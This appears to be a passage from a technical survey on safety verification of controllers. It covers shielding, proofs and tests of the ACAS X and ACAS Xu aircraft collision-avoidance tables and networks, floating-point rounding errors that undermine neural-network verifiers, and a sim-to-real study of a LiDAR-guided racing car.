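A grid shield needs a finite list of actions, but many machines accept any force or steering angle within a range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the list by checking only the action that the agent proposes. It assumes that engineers already have a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action if the backup controller could then return the system to that region within N steps without a safety violation. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

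If the equations of motion are unknown, a Gaussian process can learn them from experience. This is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. For each future step, the shield uses the model to compute an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. It then checks that every ellipsoid contains only safe states and that the last one lies inside the backup region. If each check may fail with probability 0.0001, the chance of a failure in 1,000 steps is at most 10%.

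This bound requires disturbances with a known limit, smooth dynamics and a statistical model whose uncertainty estimates are accurate. It also assumes that the predicted states are normally distributed, which is only an approximation for a nonlinear system. Goodall and Belardinelli support it with measurements.

No violations were recorded at the end of training in any of the ten test environments, each with five training runs. But violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate. A shield that learns its model while it operates is therefore least reliable early on, when the agent explores most.

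The most complex test used a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables and three continuous actions. The robot never fell, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the difficulty of finding a good backup controller and a large enough safe region.

### Experiments in grid worlds

Many shielding experiments avoid these difficulties because their environment is already a grid. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library, TempestPy, and a set of grid environments where agents move between squares, slip on tiles or avoid an opponent. A program translates each environment into the model for the shield, so the two match "by construction".

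In one test, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% kept violations rare, while the unshielded agent fell in throughout training. The limits apply to each action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so repeated risks can add up, as they did with action B.

These experiments test the shield's algorithm and its effect on learning. They provide no evidence about continuous systems, because their environments have no positions within a square and no motion between steps, and the model matches the environment exactly. To use TempestPy on a continuous system, an engineer must write both the finite model and a function that converts measurements into its states. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a "formidable challenge".

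### The price of a shield and the case for sampling

A shield can reduce performance by forbidding safe actions. In the satellite study by Brorholt and colleagues, where the agent earns rewards by visiting targets, it scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with a shield on the original grid, and 1.50 with a shield in the new coordinates. A more accurate shield can therefore help the agent learn. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield reduced performance more in a task that rewards a cart for moving at a set speed while balancing a pole. Their agent scored about 31, compared with 171 for an unshielded method that met the safety requirement in only 81% of runs.

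An agent's performance also depends on when the shield is added. In the car-following study, an agent that trained with the shield had a running cost of 6,912. When the team added the shield only after training, the cost was 11,371, because the agent had learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting.

Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling gives no hard guarantee, but defend it on practical grounds. With three samples per axis and cells no wider than 1, the ball's model included more than 99% of the transitions in a test with 100 million random states. They also argue that a game on a grid often tolerates small errors, because it already allows for the worst state in each cell. Their method took 19 minutes and the enclosures took 41 hours, even though the ball's simple equations of motion favour the reachability tool. For a more complicated system, the realistic alternative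 to a sampled shield may be a penalty, which protected the agents less well.

The test record is a good argument for using a sampled shield instead of none, but a weaker one for relying on it alone, because the tests used an agent that acts at random. A learning agent seeks the most reward. In the ball example, the agent is penalized for every hit, so it has a reason to let the ball's energy fall as far as the shield permits. It may spend much of its time near the boundary of what the shield allows, where a transition that the sampling missed does the most harm.

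Brorholt and colleagues suggest using formal methods to verify the finished shields, and their later transformation could make this practical. The reachability tool took about 0.04 seconds for each of the ball's 3.6 million cells. At that rate, 650 cells would take less than half a minute. The new cells are larger and have curved boundaries in the original coordinates, so each may take longer and its enclosure may be too loose for a proof. Even if each cell took a hundred times as long, the computation would finish within an hour.

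## Aircraft collision avoidance: decision tables tested against continuous flight

ACAS X, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision, is also a controller computed on a grid. Its designers divided a model of flight into grid points and computed the best advice at each one. Other researchers then proved which advice is safe in continuous flight and compared it with ACAS X's advice at more than 648 billion grid points.

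### From TCAS to ACAS X

In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing TCAS, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which large passenger aircraft must carry. ACAS X is a complete redesign. TCAS II still seems to be in general use. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) described ACAS X as its future replacement, and in October *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) still discussed how pilots can get more warning time by combining TCAS with another system. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb". ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

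Both versions are designed to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a danger zone shaped like a hockey puck.

The table behind ACAS X comes from a Markov decision process that estimates how likely the two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. A near collision carries a very large penalty and an alert a small one, because alerts disturb the pilot. Working backwards through the model gives every piece of advice a score at every grid point. In flight, the system interpolates the scores from the surrounding grid points and gives the highest-scoring advice. This advice is the best in the gridded model, but it may not prevent a collision in continuous flight.

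### Safe regions for continuous flight

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out, without using the decision table, the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at rate v, and the advice is to climb at a higher rate c or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a or more until the aircraft reaches c. After t seconds, the aircraft has gained at least

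vt + at²/2

while it is still accelerating, and at least

ct − (c − v)²/(2a)

after that. The advice is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this lowest path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally.

For example, suppose the aircraft is descending at 25 feet per second when it receives advice to climb at 25 feet per second, and a is a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. An intruder in level flight is 10,000 feet ahead, and the gap is closing at 500 feet per second. The intruder comes within 500 feet after 19 seconds, and by then the aircraft has gained at least 320 feet. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder is less than about 220 feet above the aircraft's starting altitude.

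If the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond, the model allows the aircraft to accelerate in the wrong direction at up to one-third g during the delay. The aircraft may then be 143 feet below its starting altitude when the intruder arrives, so the advice is safe only if the intruder is more than 243 feet below that altitude.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that if the system gives only advice that meets their conditions, and the pilot follows it, no near collision happens, however often the advice changes. The proof covers every instant, so it needs no margin for what happens between samples. They also rewrote the conditions in terms of current positions and speeds alone and proved the two forms equivalent, so a computer can test a piece of advice with simple arithmetic instead of predicting every future path.

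### The comparison at 648 billion grid points

They applied this test to run 13 of ACAS Xa, a development version. Its grid has 187 relative speeds, 37 angles, 101 distances, 25 climb rates for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of earlier advice:

187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 2.3% of these points (15,160,434,734) were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the test but some other advice passed. The other 97.7% were either safe or had no available advice that passed. With no delay, 2.4% of the points were counterexamples.

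The 97.7% figure includes the points beyond help, so it is not a safety rate. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted those points separately in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They checked only the roughly 196 billion points where the system's previous message was "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot. With a 3-second delay, about 11.6 billion of these points were beyond help and 15 billion, or 7.6%, were counterexamples. That is about the same number of counterexamples as in the earlier check, which covered more than three times as many points.

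In one counterexample from 2015, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If both continue, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, more than 1,800 feet apart. When the horizontal gap reaches zero, after 22 seconds, the aircraft is about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

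But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off about 155 feet above the starting altitude, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of that height just as the two aircraft meet. This near collision would not have happened without the advice.

Jeannin and colleagues found that a major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers began improving the parts of the system that estimate it. The developers had independently found a similar case in simulation.

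### Assumptions and false alarms

The safe regions rest on the assumptions that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and does not react, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and that the system has exact values for all positions and speeds. A grid point that passes the test may still be dangerous if the intruder turns. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to its scores in flight, for example when the ground is close or the other aircraft also has a collision avoidance system.

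The 2015 test also assumes that the pilot follows the advice forever, which produces false counterexamples. ACAS X can change its advice every second, and it often begins with mild advice to avoid disturbing the pilot. If that advice would not be enough by itself, the test counts the point as a counterexample, even if the system would strengthen the advice in time. The team turned many counterexamples into test encounters, and the full system resolved many of them with later advice.

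The 2016 paper therefore adds a weaker test, which advice passes if a later correction could still prevent a near collision. The table shows the results when the pilot may accelerate at up to a third of gravitational acceleration before responding.

| Delay before first advice takes effect | Delay before correction takes effect | Counterexamples, no correction | Counterexamples, one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
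| 0 s | 1 s | 15.43 billion | 353 million |
| 1 s | 2 s | 15.02 billion | 139 million |
| 3 s | 5 s | 14.95 billion | 278 million |
| 5 s | 7 s | 15.14 billion | 545 million |

A longer delay does not always produce more counterexamples, partly because it also creates more points where no advice can help, so none can count as better.

The remaining hundreds of millions deserve more attention because they include positions from which the system may no longer be able to correct its mistake. Some may still be false alarms, since the researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. For instance, the weaker test fixes the correction in advance, whereas ACAS X can wait to see how the aircraft has moved.

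Jeannin and colleagues discussed several ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X. One was to check the table's final choice in flight and replace it if it failed the check, which would make the safe regions a shield.

### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, and interpolation can give advice that is not the best at any surrounding point. One dimension and three pieces of advice are enough to show this:

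| Advice | Score at left grid point | Score at right grid point | Interpolated score halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Do not climb | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The chosen advice is "climb" at the left grid point and "descend" at the right, but it is "do not climb" throughout the middle fifth of the interval between them. Checking only the two grid points never tests that middle region.

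The ACAS X grid has large gaps. Neighbouring angles are 5 degrees apart, and at a range of 40,000 feet, a 5-degree deviation from a head-on course changes the passing distance by about 3,500 feet. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test but "not a verification".

The safe regions apply everywhere, so they could also be used to check whole cells. If the same advice wins at every corner of a cell, it also wins everywhere inside, and Jeannin and colleagues write that testing the corners is then sufficient. That is true only if the region's curved edge does not cut into the cell between corners. For other cells, they propose proving that no unsafe advice can win anywhere in the cell. If the proof fails, the computer flags the cell and can split it into smaller ones. This method would be sound but conservative, because advice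 may win at some points in a cell and be unsafe only at others.

### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

The original tables for ACAS Xu would have needed hundreds of gigabytes. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes how engineers reduced them to 2 gigabytes by removing grid points, then to 5 megabytes by training 45 small neural networks to approximate them. Each network covers one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Once a second, the network for the current combination selects flying straight or turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

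These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but the tools mostly checked properties of a single output, for example that a network advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Proving such a property does not show that the turn prevents a collision.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to verify the whole control loop. They round the relative position, heading and speeds to the centre of a cell before passing them to the network. All states in a cell then produce the same advice, so the network only needs to be run once per cell, whatever the network's size or type. They do not round the aircraft's motion.

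They search backwards from collisions, because the collision states are a small part of the space. The networks operate at ranges of up to 60,760 feet, an area nearly 15,000 times as large as the circle in which a collision occurs. The search works as follows:

1. Take a small set of collision states and assume which of the five commands the aircraft was following.
2. Calculate exactly where both aircraft could have been one second earlier.
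3. Divide those earlier states into rounding cells, and keep the cells where the network gives the assumed command.
4. Repeat from the remaining states.

If no states remain, the rounded system cannot reach that set of collisions. If the search reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a valid start to a collision.

With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collision states form

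4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 commands × 2 kinds of vertical motion = 1,267,200 partitions

The search usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then reran the simulation from the same starting state with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided, even with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back toward that path.

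Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers tried restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. This range has little practical use because nearly all of it is above the speeds covered by the later ACAS X standards, which Christensen and colleagues report go up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, over the ground. Just below the restricted range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and finer rounding led to a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

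### What the rounding leaves unproved

Bak and Tran warn that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe. Suppose the original network advises a left turn in one half of a cell and a right turn in the other. The rounded system uses the advice for the cell's centre throughout the cell, so the proof doesn't cover the other turn. Smaller cells reduce the difference between the two systems, but the proof still applies only to the rounded one.

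A collision found in the rounded system is easier to carry over to the original than a safety proof, because one run of the original can confirm it. Bak and Tran prove that if they keep refining the cells, they eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original, but this method cannot prove the original safe. Engineers could avoid this problem by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the aircraft uses the same controller as the proof. Bak and Tran suggest this for certification and expect it usually to reduce performance slightly.

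The analysis also leaves gaps in time, because it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each have a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, so the intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.42 seconds, between two checks. The safety proof for the restricted speed range therefore does not cover continuous flight, even for the rounded system.

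Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis by enlarging the set of collision states. A simple margin based on speed would increase the collision zone's radius from 500 to 1,700 feet. Tracking each aircraft's path between checks would require a much smaller increase, because an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second strays less than 8 feet from a straight line in one second.

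### Comparison with random simulation

An earlier assessment of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, 100 for each kind of vertical motion. Batches in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude averaged about 17 collisions. Those in which the aircraft started at different altitudes averaged 0.07, so most had none.

The simulations also missed the more surprising collisions. For aircraft at the same altitude, the own aircraft's highest speed in any simulated collision was 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. For aircraft at different altitudes, the highest speed in simulation was 343 feet per second, and the backward search found a collision at 964.

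In these simulations, the intruder flew straight. Sheikhi and Bak later ran a million simulations for each of several benchmarks. With varied starting conditions and both aircraft at the same altitude, about 8 runs in a million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, and between 410 and 600 did when it turned at a constant rate. They judged that the tools of 2023 could not yet verify the full range of starting conditions.

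Bak and Tran also compared their backward search with an earlier analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The earlier analysis built an over-approximating finite model with 74 million partitions and took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. But the earlier method applies to networks without rounding and can allow for sensor errors and pilot delays.

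### Proofs for simplified vertical networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the safe regions to neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They trained nine networks for VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on an early ACAS Xa prototype, which they note is not the system for real aircraft. The exact solver they used accepts only linear conditions, so they replaced the curved edges of the safe regions with straight lines that slightly enlarged the unsafe side. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 returned a counterexample.

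Many of these were at the border between two pieces of advice. In some places, climbing is unsafe on one side of a point and descending is unsafe on the other, so a network passes only if it switches at exactly that point, which no trained network can be expected to do everywhere. The team proposed checking only states where at least two pieces of advice are safe, which leaves a small area around such points unchecked.

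*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) checks the curved conditions exactly instead of approximating them. It proves that if a network's advice always meets the conditions in the safe region, the earlier theorem about continuous flight applies to it, with no time limit. The check covers every input in the operating range, including those between grid points.

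Of eight VerticalCAS networks tested against intruders in level flight, two were safe, though the analysis left out their "clear of conflict" messages. The other six were unsafe. For example, after advice to climb, one network switched to advising a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots act independently, and proves conditions under which the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The intruder's manoeuvres must stay within known limits, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The proofs show that a safe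 manoeuvre exists, but someone still has to check that a given table or network selects it.

### Current work

The ACAS Xu networks are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included 186 tasks on them, each with a 116-second limit, but these tasks again concern a single output rather than a whole flight.

Christensen and colleagues address the separate problem of ensuring that a network agrees with its table. They run the network at every grid point and store a correction wherever it differs from the table, so the combined system matches the table at every grid point. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone matched the table at 99.65% of points. The networks and corrections together take up less than 5 megabytes for HorizontalCAS and about 223 megabytes for VerticalCAS.

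In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table interpolates, so the two can differ between grid points. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole cells, but only at fixed speeds and with no time left before the aircraft reached the same altitude. Agreement with the table also doesn't establish safety, because a system that copied the run 13 table perfectly would reproduce its counterexamples.

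The open-source systems are much smaller than the real ones. HorizontalCAS has 53,792 grid points for each network, while Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion. None of these studies tested the versions defined by the industry standards for ACAS Xa (2018) and ACAS Xu (2020).

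## Rounding errors in verifiers and deployed code

Like most of the proofs in earlier sections, the safety proof for two VerticalCAS networks treats the networks as functions of real numbers. But a computer in an aircraft would calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. These numbers form a second grid, which such proofs usually leave out.

Floating-point numbers form an uneven grid. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart near 1 but 8 apart near 100 million. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. After every addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number on the grid.

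Rounding can invalidate a safety claim in two ways. Rounding in the verifier may lead it to accept a false claim. A claim that is true of the network in real arithmetic may also fail when the network runs on a machine, because rounding slightly changes its outputs.

### How the order of a sum can change a decision

Suppose a controller brakes if this sum is positive:

100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 − 1

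The exact value of 100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 − 1 is 2, so the controller should brake. A computer that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic must first represent 100,000,003. This lies between the floating-point numbers 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so the computer rounds it to 100,000,000 and loses the 3. The next two steps give 0 and −1, so the controller does not brake. If the computer cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 2 and the controller brakes.

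Rounding can give a sum the wrong sign when the exact result is tiny compared with the terms, even if the terms aren't large. Dividing all the terms by 100 million reduces the exact sum to 0.00000002 and leads to the same two decisions.

A neural network adds up many products in each layer, in an order that depends on the software library and the chip. *TAO* (2025) notes that results can also vary between runs, because of how sums are ordered, operations are merged and work is scheduled. Some systems eliminate this variation, but they run slower and take more engineering work.

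Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), an activation function in some networks that never decreases in real arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can separate the outputs of two inputs by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. The Kη margin for neural certificates therefore needs an extra allowance for rounding to cover the deployed controller.

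### A verifier that accepts false claims

Most experiments on rounding use image classifiers instead of controllers. The verifier must prove robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image within a set distance of a given one. MIPVerify, a widely studied verifier, turns this into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. In theory MIPVerify is complete, so it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, but the solver calculates in floating point.

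In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network whose output depends on what remains after two huge numbers cancel, as in the braking example. When the network runs, it adds its terms in an order that preserves the remainder, but the solver loses it. They ran MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of the network with each of three solvers, and it declared every version robust, although none was.

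They then hid such a network in a handwritten-digit classifier as a switch that changes the label when the image contains a small mark. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original classifier, although the true figure for the altered classifier was 100%.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the huge numbers no longer cancelled exactly, which disables the switch in about half of cases. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. The defence is specific to this attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

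### One network, five implementations

Verifiers can also be wrong about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two ordinary networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They darkened images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then searched the certified range for an image that the network labelled differently when run. They did this for 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution, the networks' main operation.

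| Implementation | False claims, MNIST | False claims, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. The weights are the same in every row, so a proof about the network in real arithmetic applies equally to all of them. In total, 82 of the 320 searches succeeded. Jia and Rinard chose images at the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, since both the verifier and the network introduce rounding errors.

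CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certifications for the darkened images. It did produce a false certification when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves.

### Correct proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Murray isolates the second kind of failure by testing a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The certifier multiplies a Lipschitz constant by the radius to bound how far the winning label's lead can shrink, and certifies the image if the lead exceeds this bound. The bound is usually too high, which leaves slack that might absorb the rounding.

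It doesn't always. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, by searching close to the boundary between two labels:

| Network arithmetic | Radii at which false certificates appeared |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A search around ordinary test images found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic at the usual radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. For practical purposes, the certifier's results were correct for these networks, but only because the networks' rounding errors happened to be small, which the certifier does not check.

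To show how rounding errors can invalidate certificates, Murray altered the networks so that their calculations produce large numbers that then cancel out. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the other two networks, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%), and it may have missed other false certificates.

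Murray also describes hidden switches that are triggered by the machine running the network instead of by the image. A network with such a switch behaves differently when the precision or the order of summation changes. Even a verifier that uses exact arithmetic will miss the switch unless it models the machine that will run the network.

### Errors that a controller repeats

Unlike a classifier, which labels each image separately, a controller repeatedly acts on the results of its earlier errors. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only drive forwards, towards a wall at distance p. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v ≥ 0 such that p − Tv ≥ 0, so in real arithmetic it never hits the wall.

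At the wall, the controller must output exactly zero. If rounding makes the speed slightly positive, the robot creeps forwards. Stopping 1 centimetre earlier only delays the collision, because at 0.01 millimetres per second the robot covers that distance in about 17 minutes. Letting the robot reverse and requiring p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error in the speed, fixes the problem.

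Teuber and colleagues generalise this into a method for neural-network controllers. They treat the error as an opponent's move and prove that the system stays safe, with no time limit, for every error up to δ. A program called Daisy then chooses how many bits each variable needs to keep the rounding error below δ. They found that the VerticalCAS conditions tolerated small errors, but a cruise-control rule that had earlier been proved safe tolerated no error in its output, so they had to change it.

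### Interval arithmetic and verified compilation

A program can also detect when rounding might change a decision by using interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the braking example, the first addition gives the interval from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. The next two steps give 0 to 8 and then −1 to 7. The last interval contains the exact answer, 2, but also negative numbers, so the program can flag the sign as unreliable.

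Bohrer and colleagues use this method in VeriPhy, their tool for extending proofs about equations to machine code. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the step is necessary because the monitors that check a controller at run time are mathematically correct but written in real arithmetic, which no computer can execute without error.

VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. The monitor accepts the controller's choice only if the result is true, and otherwise it uses a fallback such as stopping. Bohrer and colleagues prove that any comparison that is true for the intervals is also true for the real numbers inside them. To prevent an overflow like the one that destroyed Ariane 5, the program adds in 64 bits and replaces any out-of-range bound with infinity. The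 verified compiler, CakeML, preserves this behavior in the machine code.

As with a shield, the controller itself needs no proof, so its rounding errors can remain unknown. However, the robot may stop unnecessarily.

Rounding has very little effect on the team's robot. The program measures speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres, so speed times time is always a whole number of micrometres, and the test d ≥ εV involves no rounding once the program has its readings. The distance sensor, however, can be wrong by 3 centimetres, or 30,000 micrometres. The proof assumes that the sensor is exact, since each reading becomes an interval of zero width. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could in principle represent the sensor's error.

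### Repairing proofs about networks

Murray accounts for rounding in neural networks by requiring a larger safety margin. The winning label's lead must exceed the Lipschitz bound plus a bound on the rounding error that holds for every input within the radius. A second version tightens the rounding bound by comparing the network with a 64-bit run before deployment. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the certifier approves.

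| Dataset | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, basic bound | 32-bit, tightened bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The margin does not reduce the number of images the certifier approves in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier approves none. The result also depends on how a tool adds up its rounding errors. On the CIFAR-10 network, the verifier ERAN's result falls from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% in 32-bit, because ERAN adds an allowance for every product and the allowances compound from layer to layer.

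Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error.

Another option is to prove the property for the exact operations that the machine performs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* takes this approach, testing general software verifiers on neural network code. Murray reports that its networks have at most 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solve few of the problems. Such a proof also covers only one implementation. Zombori and colleagues point out that if the hardware may add numbers in any order, the proof must cover every order. Conventional controllers perform far fewer operations than neural networks. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) designs them using a model that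 includes both the time steps and the finite precision.

Jia and Rinard suggest making the network coarser. If, for example, every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of 0.01, then every exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.0001. If the machine's error is below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. All implementations then produce the same results, which match those in the proof. However, researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

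### Rounding error beside grid error

In most proofs on a grid, rounding is a minor correction. For example, the neural certificate with L_V = 2 and L_f = 1.5 needed a margin of 0.07 at a grid radius of 0.005. If rounding changes the controller's output by at most δ, the certificate's next value changes by at most L_V L_f δ = 3δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the extra margin is 0.000003, about 23,000 times smaller than the grid's. But if low-precision hardware raises δ to 0.01, the extra margin is 0.03, nearly half the grid's. The verifier's own rounding requires additional margin.

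A controller stored as a table of inputs is even less vulnerable to rounding errors, because it only has to look up the current cell. Rounding can still put a state near a border into the wrong cell, but slightly enlarged cells account for this error, as they do for sensor errors. The program that builds the finite model must also round its enclosures outwards.

Even a tiny error matters when a proof has no margin. In the system x⁺ = 3x + u with the safe band |x| ≤ 0.25, the grid of radius 0.05 left a margin of 0.1, millions of times larger than a 32-bit rounding error in numbers of this size. With a radius of exactly 1/12, the controller u = −3c is still safe in real arithmetic, since the next state never exceeds 3/12 = 0.25 in magnitude. But the margin is then zero, so the slightest error in u can push a state out of the band.

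A coarse grid can remove the mismatch between a network and its proof. With Bak and Tran's input rounding, engineers could run the aircraft's own software once for each cell, use the outputs in the proof, and store the same outputs in the aircraft as a table.

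## Verified controllers tested in simulators and on hardware

A controller whose code matches its equations exactly may still behave differently on hardware than in a simulator or model, because the equations may not describe the machine accurately. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Some teams have explored it by verifying a controller on one model and then running it in a different simulator or on hardware.

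### A racing car in a corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled corner in a corridor. The car's only sensor was a LiDAR unit with 1,081 rays and a range of 5 metres, which took ten readings a second. The throttle was constant, which gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

The model has one set of equations for the car's position, speed and heading, and another for the length of each ray, given the car's position and the walls. If the heading is slightly uncertain, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier must check both possibilities. The number of possibilities multiplies with every ray, so the networks used only 21, 41 or 61 rays.

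The team wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to round the corner. They used Verisig, a tool that follows the closed loop forward in time, and cut the strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower if the proof failed. Verisig verified 10 of the 12 networks with 21 rays, averaging 1.1 to 6.4 hours per slice. It finished 98 of 100 slices for one network with 41 rays and verified no network with 61 rays.

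The researchers then drove all 12 of the 21-ray networks, including the two unverified ones, in a real corridor with the same dimensions. This corridor had reflective surfaces, which can deflect a ray and make it look as if there were no obstacle in that direction. Each network made ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. DDPG and TD3 are the learning algorithms that trained the networks.

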